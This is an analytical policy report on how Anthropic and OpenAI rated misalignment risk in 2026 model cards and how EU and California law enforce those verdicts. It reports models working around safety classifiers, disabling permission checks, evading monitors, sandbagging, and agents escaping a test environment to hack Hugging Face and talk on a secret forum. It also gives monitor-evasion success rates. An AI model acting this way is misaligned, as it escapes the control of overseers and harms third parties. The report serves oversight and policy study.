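Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment several times in 2026, and its wording changed gradually.

| Model | Released | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | "very low but not negligible" |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June | "very low alignment risk, though higher than for previous Sonnet models" |
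| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | "very low", with the same comparison to models before Mythos Preview |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | "low rather than very low" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | "low" |

The first rating comes from a separate sabotage report, which Anthropic wrote to keep a commitment recorded in the Opus 4.6 card. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi quotes the rating for that model. He thinks the trend is real, because alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, and he expects the risk to keep rising. He also warns that the absence of a disaster so far is not strong evidence that the risk is small.

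Anthropic supported the rating for Opus 5 mainly by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new concerning alignment properties in it. Anthropic had used similar reasoning for Opus 4.8, which it said did not advance its capability frontier. This method saves work and is reasonable when two models are closely related, but it depends on tests that could reveal a new tendency to misbehave. If those tests missed a fault in the first model, the ratings for both models could be too favourable.

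For Opus 5.5, Anthropic relied on the August Risk Report. In that report, the company raised its risk rating because of the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, although it thought its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". The higher rating allowed for the possibility that those arguments were wrong. The Code requires a safety margin for the same kind of uncertainty, but Anthropic doesn't describe the higher rating as a safety margin.

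The new rating covers Anthropic's models together, so the different labels for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 don't show that the newer model is more dangerous. Opus 5.5 got the best score of any model so far on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, which runs models through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also describes it as much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or exceed the limits people have set for it.

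Opus 5.5's good audit score supports a claim about misalignment much better than a general claim that the model is safe. In agent tests without the safeguards Anthropic normally adds, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Those tests measure misuse, and a model that readily obeys a criminal may also readily obey the people supervising it.

Neither label has a numerical definition, so the change is hard to interpret. Suppose "very low" meant an annual chance of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000, and "low" meant a chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A ninefold rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 11,000 would leave the label unchanged, but a further rise of about a fifth, to 1 in 9,000, would change it. Anthropic partly avoided this problem in the spring by adding that the risk was "very low, but higher" than before.

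### The evidence on covert abilities

Mythos 5.1 gave stronger grounds than earlier models did for doubting Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Claude Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing.

Anthropic had meanwhile replaced its main monitor, which had used Claude Opus 4.6, with one that used the stronger Opus 4.8. It compared each model with the monitor of its own time:

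| Model | Monitor | Undetected successes, written reasoning on | Undetected successes, written reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 15% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | 13.9% | 22% |

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly more able to undermine current oversight than Mythos Preview was at its release. The figures support this when written reasoning is on, but with it off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded about 1.47 times as often as Mythos Preview (22 ÷ 15), a difference that is harder to dismiss. The higher figure may be less relevant to Opus 5.5 because, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), developers can't switch its reasoning off.

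The comparison also shows that Anthropic is judging oversight by whether it has kept pace with the models. Anthropic accepts a success rate of around 15% partly because it accepted a similar rate before. A developer could meet this standard indefinitely without reducing the rate, so it would need a separate argument that 15% is tolerable, for example that models in ordinary use almost never try.

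Anthropic's internal monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in each one the model was trying to finish the user's task. The percentage is reassuring, but the number of cases depends on how much the company uses the model. A rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 5,000 cases in 50 million completions. The figure also excludes any cases the monitoring didn't detect.

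Anthropic also acknowledges that its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 was somewhat weaker than its assessment of Mythos 5, because it had used the newer model internally for less time when it wrote the August report. The newest model will usually have this problem, because a company that releases a model promptly can't first collect months of experience with it.

### Whether the rating affected the release

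Anthropic rated the risk "very low" when it released Opus 5 and "low" when it released Opus 5.5. Its voluntary policy requires it to describe the risk but attaches no consequence to that change. The safeguards it discusses most prominently for Opus 5.5 respond to other findings. It kept the biological safeguards from Fable 5.1 because of Opus 5.5's knowledge of weapons, and widened the margin against jailbreaks because of the model's skill at hacking.

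Help Net Security reports one addition that could reduce harm from misalignment, a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before the agent takes them. But it doesn't link the classifier to the rating, and the same tool would also stop a well-aligned agent from making a damaging mistake.

Some level of misalignment would presumably stop a release. In February, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had become better at concealing sabotage and more inclined to exceed its instructions when using a computer, but that none of these increases "rose to levels that affected our deployment assessment". This implies that a larger increase could have affected the assessment, but doesn't specify how much larger. The rating therefore seems to have affected what Anthropic told the public about Opus 5.5 more than whether it released the model.

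### OpenAI's comparison with its previous model

In its *Safety overview* (2026), which also opens the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead concludes that Astra is "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", an earlier OpenAI model. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

This is useful evidence of progress, but it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Suppose Sol received 200 flags and Astra 100. If customers then gave Astra twice as much work, the total number of incidents would stay the same. Astra is also more capable, so each incident could do more damage. Judging whether the absolute risk is acceptable would require considering how often the model misbehaves, how much work it does and how much harm each failure could cause.

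OpenAI is more candid about monitoring, which it says has become harder. Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. Astra succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to underperform in tests without being caught, and it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall.

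Based on these results, Astra appears to come close to the second loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's framework from before summer 2026. That tier combines expert-level usefulness with a reliable ability to evade evaluations. OpenAI doesn't place Astra in a tier in the safety overview, so readers can't use the published framework to check its verdict. But it prominently announces that Astra has reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework.

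OpenAI claimed more in its marketing than its evidence supported. Transformer, an AI news site, quotes its description of Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and contrasts it with the card's findings on monitoring and the model's awareness of tests. In the safety overview's alignment results, OpenAI compares Astra only with its own models, which can't establish that Astra is better aligned than every other company's models.

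*GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* raises a broader objection to the alignment claim, arguing that counts of flags in everyday tasks can't justify general conclusions about alignment. It makes the same criticism of Anthropic. Everyday tasks reveal common faults, such as an agent deleting files without permission, but are much less likely to reveal what a model would do with a rare chance to escape supervision.

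OpenAI revised the card's alignment section on 9 September, six days after the release. It clarified which tests it had built after training and how one test related to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents attacked another company. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revision made the card more accurate, but people who decided to use Astra in its first week had read a less qualified version.

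### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company shelved the release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a failure of propensity rather than capability.

The law could have required this decision. The Code and OpenAI's framework, which California can enforce, both rule out a release if the company judges the remaining risk unacceptable. But there is no public evidence that the company formally made that judgment or that a regulator intervened.

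The timing also gives reason to doubt that the law was the main cause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September under the same Code and California statute, despite its reduced monitorability. The legal duties did not change in the next four weeks, so they can't by themselves explain why OpenAI released one model and held back the other. They could still have made the company more careful once it had the bad results.

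Over the summer, OpenAI had changed its own standards by introducing alignment tests that could block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted use before more employees could work with it. OpenAI attributes its controls on internal use to the Preparedness Framework and the Hugging Face incident. It also highlighted Astra's ability to stay "within its authorized scope" as an improvement over Sol. Releasing a successor that failed on the same point would have undermined a claim OpenAI had made only weeks earlier.

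These standards largely grew out of incidents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August after introducing new safety and security requirements. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused other tool-using work with its most capable models. A model that exceeded its authorised scope would have looked especially alarming that month.

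By contrast, OpenAI slowed the release of the first Astra model because it might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. OpenAI could cite a published threshold for that delay, but its published tiers for loss of control don't limit how often a model may exceed its instructions, so outsiders can't tell how badly GPT-6.1 Astra failed or what result would have been good enough.

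The best explanation is therefore that the test results failed to meet standards that OpenAI had tightened after its incidents, and that the law was a less direct influence. Confirming this would require the company's internal record of the decision, which neither regime is likely to make public. Both regimes require reports on a model when it is released, so a company that abandons a release may never have to write them.

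### Why before-and-after differences don't prove the law's effect

Any study of published cards is distorted because cards describe only models that companies decided to release. If a law led companies to hold back their most dangerous models, the cards would not record those decisions and might look the same as before, because the models with the worst results would be missing.

Several other things changed at the same time as the law. Models became more capable, which gave companies more risks to write about. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy around regular Risk Reports in February 2026, which probably explains much of the change from naming a safeguard standard to rating the risk. Agents broke into real companies' systems during tests, and critics examined each new card within days. Companies may also have changed their cards before the law required it, in which case comparing the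 months before and after would understate the law's effect.

Commentators can easily mistake a decision that complies with the Code for one made because of it. An article on Mondaq presents Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to selected partners as an example of following the Code, which recommends measures of this kind. But the article also reports Anthropic's own explanation, that it wanted to reduce misuse and give defenders time to prepare. Both explanations could be true. The decision's fit with the Code shows only that Anthropic could follow the Code and pursue its own aims at the same time.

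Better evidence would connect a specific change with a specific legal rule. Help Net Security reports that the watermarking in Opus 5.5 is designed to comply with the EU AI Act. The misalignment rating has no such explicit attribution. Anthropic's manipulation tier is also promising evidence, because it corresponds to a risk that is on the Code's list but not in SB 53. This evidence would be weaker if Anthropic had used a similar threshold before it signed the Code.

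A study would also need earlier cards as a baseline. The spring 2025 cards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 would be better baselines than the card for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic published after the EU's rules began to apply. Researchers could then check whether cards changed more at companies covered by a rule than at other companies.

Suppose that 10% of cards in both groups named conditions that would undo the verdict before the Code applied. Afterwards, 50% of signatories' cards did so, compared with 35% of other companies' cards. The Code's estimated effect would be the difference between the two increases:

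(50 − 10) − (35 − 10) = 15 percentage points

The other 25 points would reflect changes that affected everyone. This method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the Code, which is doubtful here. Companies chose whether to sign, and those that signed may already have been more willing to explain their decisions. With so few leading developers, a change at one company could also account for most of the result.

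SB 53 offers a cleaner comparison in principle, because a developer can't choose whether it applies. Only developers with revenue above $500 million must summarise their risk assessments. If summaries were much more detailed just above that threshold than just below it, the law would be a likely reason. In practice, the comparison is hard to make because few companies with revenue near the threshold can afford to train a frontier model.

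### Independent assessments

Searches found no independent study that checked a sample of published cards against the Code or SB 53. Existing work either examines individual cards closely or tests the models themselves.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes "outruns the evidence", especially in the alignment assessment. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Opus 4.8 may have recognised some of the tests, and Anthropic used AI models to judge its behaviour, which could share its blind spots. The author also questions why Anthropic wrote no new Risk Report for the model, and says it gave too little attention to a decline in the model's resistance to attacks when using a computer. The author acknowledges that none of these points shows that Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but together they make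 the "very low" risk judgement less certain than it sounds.

thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, makes a similar complaint about a capability finding. Anthropic counted some failures in long research experiments, such as the model sitting idle for hours, as evidence of its limits. He replied that a competent user would notice such a problem and fix it, so the test may have underestimated what people could get the model to do. If he is right, the problem also affects misalignment ratings that depend partly on a model being too limited to cause great harm.

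Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models from nine companies on the Code's four specified risks. They gave each model reworded versions of 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, and also put it under pressure in simulated work situations. They left the original wording out of the final scores because models may have seen it during training. Two AI models graded answers that had no fixed scoring rule.

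The researchers' overview gives these scores for six companies, with higher numbers meaning safer behaviour:

| Company | Loss of control | All four risks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| OpenAI | 64.4 | 67.5 |
| xAI | 60.2 | 59.6 |
| Google | 52.9 | 50.9 |
| Meta | 32.5 | 33.9 |
| Mistral | 25.2 | 17.9 |

The scores suggest large differences between companies, but they don't show how Google, xAI, Meta or Mistral word their verdicts. Whatever its score, a company could publish a frank card that explains the risk in detail, or publish almost nothing. Emmerson and colleagues say that the index doesn't measure legal compliance.

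The index is more useful for showing how much a verdict can depend on how a developer combines its results. When the researchers counted only each model's worst response to an item, instead of the average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A developer that reports averages could therefore give a much more favourable impression than one that reports the worst case, even if both used the same tests. For loss of control, the worst case may be more informative, because a single successful escape could matter more than thousands of harmless answers.

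The dashboard also lets users decide how much a model's capability should count against it. It combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, giving capability a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

When a model is better behaved but also more capable, Anthropic and OpenAI have to decide how much weight to give each change, but neither states the weighting in its verdict. An invented example shows how the weighting can change the result. One model scores 75 for safety and 60 for capability, and a weaker one scores 25 for safety and 20 for capability. If capability has no weight, the first model leads by 75 to 25. At a weight of 0.5, it leads by about 55 to 45. At 0.75, the weaker model leads by about 60 to 47 because it can do less damage.

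The index also has weaknesses. Its two AI graders came from Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies with the highest overall scores, although these graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. A human reviewer found that only 83% of the reworded items in a sample still tested the same harm, and only 10 of the 21 people who tried the dashboard said they understood what its scores do not represent.

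## Who checks the statements and what happens when they are wrong

The European Commission can demand the evidence behind a developer's risk-acceptance statement, test the model itself and, as a last resort, have it taken off the market. By late November 2026, the only step it had publicly taken was to ask questions. California's Attorney General can ask a court for a penalty, mainly when a developer has misled people, failed to produce a required document or report, or broken its own rules.

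### The AI Office's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It does so through the AI Office, under four articles of the Act.

| Article | What the Commission may do | How it could use this against a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and other information | Obtain the test records and reasoning behind the verdict |
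| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | Check whether the model behaves as the developer says |
| 93 | Require compliance or further safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Overrule the decision to release |
| 101 | Impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Penalise a breach, a misleading answer or a refusal to cooperate |

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can conduct its own evaluation. The AI Act appears to have no direct counterpart to SB 53's ban on misleading public statements about risk, so a developer that exaggerates in a system card risks an EU fine mainly if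 it repeats the exaggeration to the Office.

The 3% ceiling applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicts that corrective orders will outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider can prove compliance could do more damage than a single fine.

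The Office needs staff and equipment to test a model itself. The experts who led the drafting of the Code urged the Commission in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. In September 2026, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts also helps, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Under the Act, the panel can alert the Office to a model that it believes poses a systemic risk, which can lead to an evaluation.

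### Whether the Office can reject a developer's level of acceptable risk

The Office can clearly challenge a signatory's process, for example if the signatory skipped a required test, left out the safety margin or gave no reasons. It is less clear whether the Office can also object that the accepted risk is too high, because the Code lets signatories set their own risk tiers.

Article 93 lets the Commission require further safeguards when its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. This test doesn't refer to the developer's tiers. Suppose the Office tested Heron, the invented coding agent, and found that it got past its monitor in 20% of attempts instead of the reported 3%. The Commission could require a better monitor even if Heron's developer had followed its framework exactly.

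The Commission can therefore reject the result for a particular model if it has evidence from that model. It would be harder to reject a number on its own, such as a tier that begins at 50%, because the Code requires only that tiers be "appropriate". Imposing a fine is harder still, because Article 101 requires the infringement to be intentional or negligent. A developer that had chosen its tier carefully and explained the choice would probably receive an order first, and could challenge any fine in the EU's Court of Justice.

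Martino Lena argues that the Office "is enforcing against definitions it has little power over". This describes the Office's routine work fairly but gives too little weight to Article 93. One of her examples shows the difficulty. With GPT-6 Astra's reasoning now harder to monitor, OpenAI treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. This is a kind of acceptance criterion, but the Office can't apply it without knowing how OpenAI measures the loss and how much would be too much.

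When enforcement of the AI Act began, the Commission named loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission thus appears to interpret the Act itself as requiring these providers to manage this risk, even if they haven't signed the Code. Only signatories, however, have promised to follow the Code's procedure for accepting the risk.

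### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that they went to more than 30 companies and covered safety and copyright. Mondaq applies that figure only to the copyright requests, which went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If that is right, far fewer companies had to answer questions about safety.

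The safety requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. According to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Office considered the documents insufficient.

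By 9 November, all the companies had replied and the Office was analysing their answers, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Diário de Notícias (*Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*) and three other Portuguese news outlets. Three days earlier, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents escaped from test environments, asking how many there had been, which had affected Europe and which models were responsible. The companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission lacked complete information and had learned of some cases from the press.

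The November questions relate more closely to the release verdict than the August ones did. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they also cover how the companies have changed their risk assessments, as well as reports that new models are harder to monitor. If a company answers that it has changed nothing, the Office could ask why the company's earlier justification for release still holds.

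In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said that requests for information are the usual first step and that investigations could follow, though some press reports said the Commission was already investigating the two companies. There is no public sign that the Office has rejected any developer's acceptance of risk.

Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That is reasonable, but it could discourage candour. A developer that writes "high" in its verdict gives the regulator a reason to act, and may attract less attention if it writes "low" on the same evidence. The Office can correct this incentive only by checking "low" verdicts at least as carefully as "high" ones. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups similarly say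 that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

### California's single enforcer

Only California's Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. A customer, competitor or campaign group can send him evidence but can't bring the case. He can seek penalties on four grounds: a developer failed to publish or send a compliant document, made a prohibited statement about risk, failed to report an incident, or failed to comply with its own framework.

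The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, that is 0.01%. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so if a developer repeated a false claim in a system card, a blog post and an interview, the Attorney General and the company might disagree about whether that was one violation or three. The Act also doesn't expressly allow the Attorney General to stop a release or have a model withdrawn.

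The penalty clause has another gap, because it covers only large frontier developers. The Act also forbids smaller frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but sets no penalty if they do.

SB 53's good-faith defence protects statements that were honest and reasonable, but it doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply with a framework. If Heron's developer released the model with a weaker monitor than its framework required, a sincere belief that the monitor was good enough would not be a formal defence. A court could still be persuaded by that belief that the violation was minor and deserved a small penalty.

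The Attorney General can't easily discover such violations from outside, so he depends partly on employees. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The company may not use a contract to silence them. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update on the investigation.

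Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation for a report can sue without the Attorney General. Once the employee shows the report contributed to the retaliation, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This may be the part of the law that most directly protects an accurate verdict, because the people who know a "low" risk rating is wrong probably work on the tests. However, an engineer with no responsibility for these risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

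The EU's anonymous reporting tool is open to contractors as well as employees. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission about its provider. Members of the public have a separate complaints tool, but Help Net Security's guide to reporting violations explains that this tool doesn't cover providers' duties under Article 55. The public therefore can't use it to dispute a release verdict.

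Virkkunen said in November that several American states were investigating the summer's incidents, but she didn't name the states or the laws involved. It is unclear whether California was among them.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Developers' duty to comply with their own frameworks caused a public dispute within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, a step the company described as a precaution.

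The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, which the group said the High rating required. Such safeguards are meant to prevent behavior such as a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work.

OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. Its critics considered the wording clear, and the Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked that autonomy.

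Under both readings, a model with both abilities would need the safeguards. The readings differ only for a model that is highly capable in cybersecurity but can't work alone for long, and OpenAI said it had released such a model. The Attorney General could therefore win either by persuading a court that the Midas Project had read the framework correctly, or by accepting OpenAI's reading and proving that the model was more autonomous than the company believed.

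The second route would be difficult without access to OpenAI's tests. The first would raise the question of who decides what an unclear framework means, which SB 53 doesn't answer. In contract disputes, courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it. A framework isn't a contract, and a court might hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule with two plausible meanings. Courts usually hesitate because people need fair warning of what the law forbids, but that reason is weaker when the company wrote the rule itself.

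If courts accepted developers' own readings of unclear wording, a company could choose the most convenient meaning after seeing its test results. Always choosing the stricter meaning would encourage developers to write clearly, though they might also promise less. A fairer test might be whether the company had adopted its reading before the dispute. Internal records would support OpenAI if they showed that staff had applied the autonomy condition to earlier models, but not if they showed that staff had first discussed it in the week of the release.

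The case also shows how enforcing voluntary caution could discourage it. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the High level but treated it as though it had. If this exposed the company to a penalty that a lower rating would have avoided, other developers may conclude that caution increases their legal risk. The Attorney General could reduce this disincentive by treating a precautionary rating as a reason for a smaller penalty.

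SB 53's duty to comply may also not have covered the disputed wording. The wording was in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI now describes as voluntary and keeps separate from its legal framework. If the two were already separate in February, the Attorney General might have had to argue instead that OpenAI had misled people about how it managed catastrophic risk, and the company could have relied on the good-faith defence.

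The outcome is unclear. At the time, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project couldn't force a court to decide, because only the Attorney General can seek a penalty.

### The Hugging Face incident under both regimes

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on how well they could carry out cyberattacks escaped from the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to do better on the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test. Rules that mostly take effect when a company releases a model are hard to apply to this incident.

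Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act's definition, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights law. It doesn't mention hacking as such, but under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories promise to report any serious cybersecurity breach that their model caused, including cyberattacks. Because the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, a developer could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also caused one of the harms listed in the Act.

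Another problem is that OpenAI was testing unreleased technology. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, and Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, this puts testing out of the Act's reach. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI hadn't intended to test in the real world.

Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One reason is that a model can cause harm before it is on the market. If some version of GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, the Office could tie the incident to a model that the Act plainly covers. The exemption would have been a stronger defence if only the unreleased model had been involved.

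OpenAI's promises under the Code cover more than the Act does on this narrow reading, because Commitment 9 applies to the whole life of a model, including development. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission can impose fines only for breaches of the Act. A signatory that didn't report an incident during early testing might therefore break its promise without breaching the Act. The question didn't arise in this case because OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident.

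**California.** *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), written soon after the incident became public, concludes that SB 53 arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report it. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury to a person, and there was none. The only remaining kind is deception of the developer that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

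They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but note that the agents may simply have used every available means to complete their task. They also think the exception for evaluations probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not deception. The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, since the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

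Later reports strengthened the case for deception. Diário de Notícias describes the agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages on a secret forum, which looks more like evading oversight than solving a problem by unusual means. But this doesn't settle whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. A company must answer that question to know whether it has to report, yet officials might need the report to answer it. Arnold and Llerena make the same objection to the law's design.

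| | EU, for a signatory of the Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Was the incident reportable? | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Arguably not |
| Who would receive the report? | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | The Office of Emergency Services |
| When is the first report due? | Within five days of learning of the model's involvement | Within 15 days of discovering the incident |
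| What must it contain? | The harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the response, with a root-cause analysis later | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use |
| What will the public learn? | Nothing automatically | Only anonymised, combined information, published yearly from 2027 |

OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the attack on 21 July, so the Code's five-day deadline passed no later than 26 July. The Commission couldn't yet have fined OpenAI for missing that deadline, because its enforcement powers began a week later.

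The incident also bears on OpenAI's release verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary safeguards were off during the test, so OpenAI could argue that the version its customers used remained safe. This argument is good if the justification for releasing Sol rested on those safeguards, but much weaker if it also assumed that the model was unlikely to exceed its instructions, or that OpenAI would quickly notice if it did. Besides updating the Model Report, a signatory must review its whole framework if an incident suggests that one of its models poses unacceptable risks, and record any times it failed to follow the framework.

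There was no release verdict to undermine for the unreleased model, but the Code still applied, since a signatory may continue developing or using a model only if it considers the risks acceptable. OpenAI therefore had to be able to justify continuing to develop or use the model, but it didn't have to send the AI Office a report on it until release. The Office could ask for OpenAI's reasons before then, though it might again have to argue about the research exemption.

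California would learn about the risks of an unreleased model mainly from the developer's confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a rule can backfire unless the law also sets a minimum standard for the assessments, because a company can avoid reporting bad news by assessing less. They prefer regular reports on unreleased models, and would extend incident reporting to unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even if nobody is hurt.

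### Outside evaluators and the people responsible for risk

A regulator usually learns about a faulty verdict after the release. Outside evaluators could find the fault earlier if they are competent, independent and have enough access.

The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where the AI Office proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations attended and generally welcomed the proposal, though some raised concerns. A common score would make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly but inexperienced tester.

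After a model's release, the Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to its written reasoning where available. Evaluators who follow certain rules are protected from retaliation, and the developer normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These rights are valuable because they let evaluators publicly contradict a verdict, but they begin only once the model is on the market, so they wouldn't have helped anyone examine OpenAI's unreleased model in July.

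Embedded evaluators could fill this gap. They are outsiders with long-term access similar to an employee's, including to internal models, staff and documents. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the Office will hold a workshop on the idea in January 2027 to discuss how long evaluators should stay, who should grade them and when a developer may redact their findings. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies. She also points out that much still depends on the developers' goodwill. Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, then promised days later to accept embedded evaluators.

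The longer evaluators work inside a company, the more they can learn about how a model behaves in everyday use, which is the evidence that short tests for misalignment most often lack. But they may also come to share the company's assumptions. The Office plans to discuss rotating individual evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, which suggests it takes this danger seriously.

The Code is also meant to create a check inside the company. Commitment 8 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. In the suggested arrangement, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. An executive without those commercial duties monitors them, and an internal auditor or similar person tells the board whether the system works. The company must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.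 The European Commission has published a legal analysis of these rules with a detailed checklist for assigning the roles.

This division could have helped in a dispute such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone outside the product team would have had the job of asking, before the release, whether the framework required more safeguards. That makes an objection more likely, but the executive in charge of monitoring still works for the company, and the Code doesn't give that person a veto.

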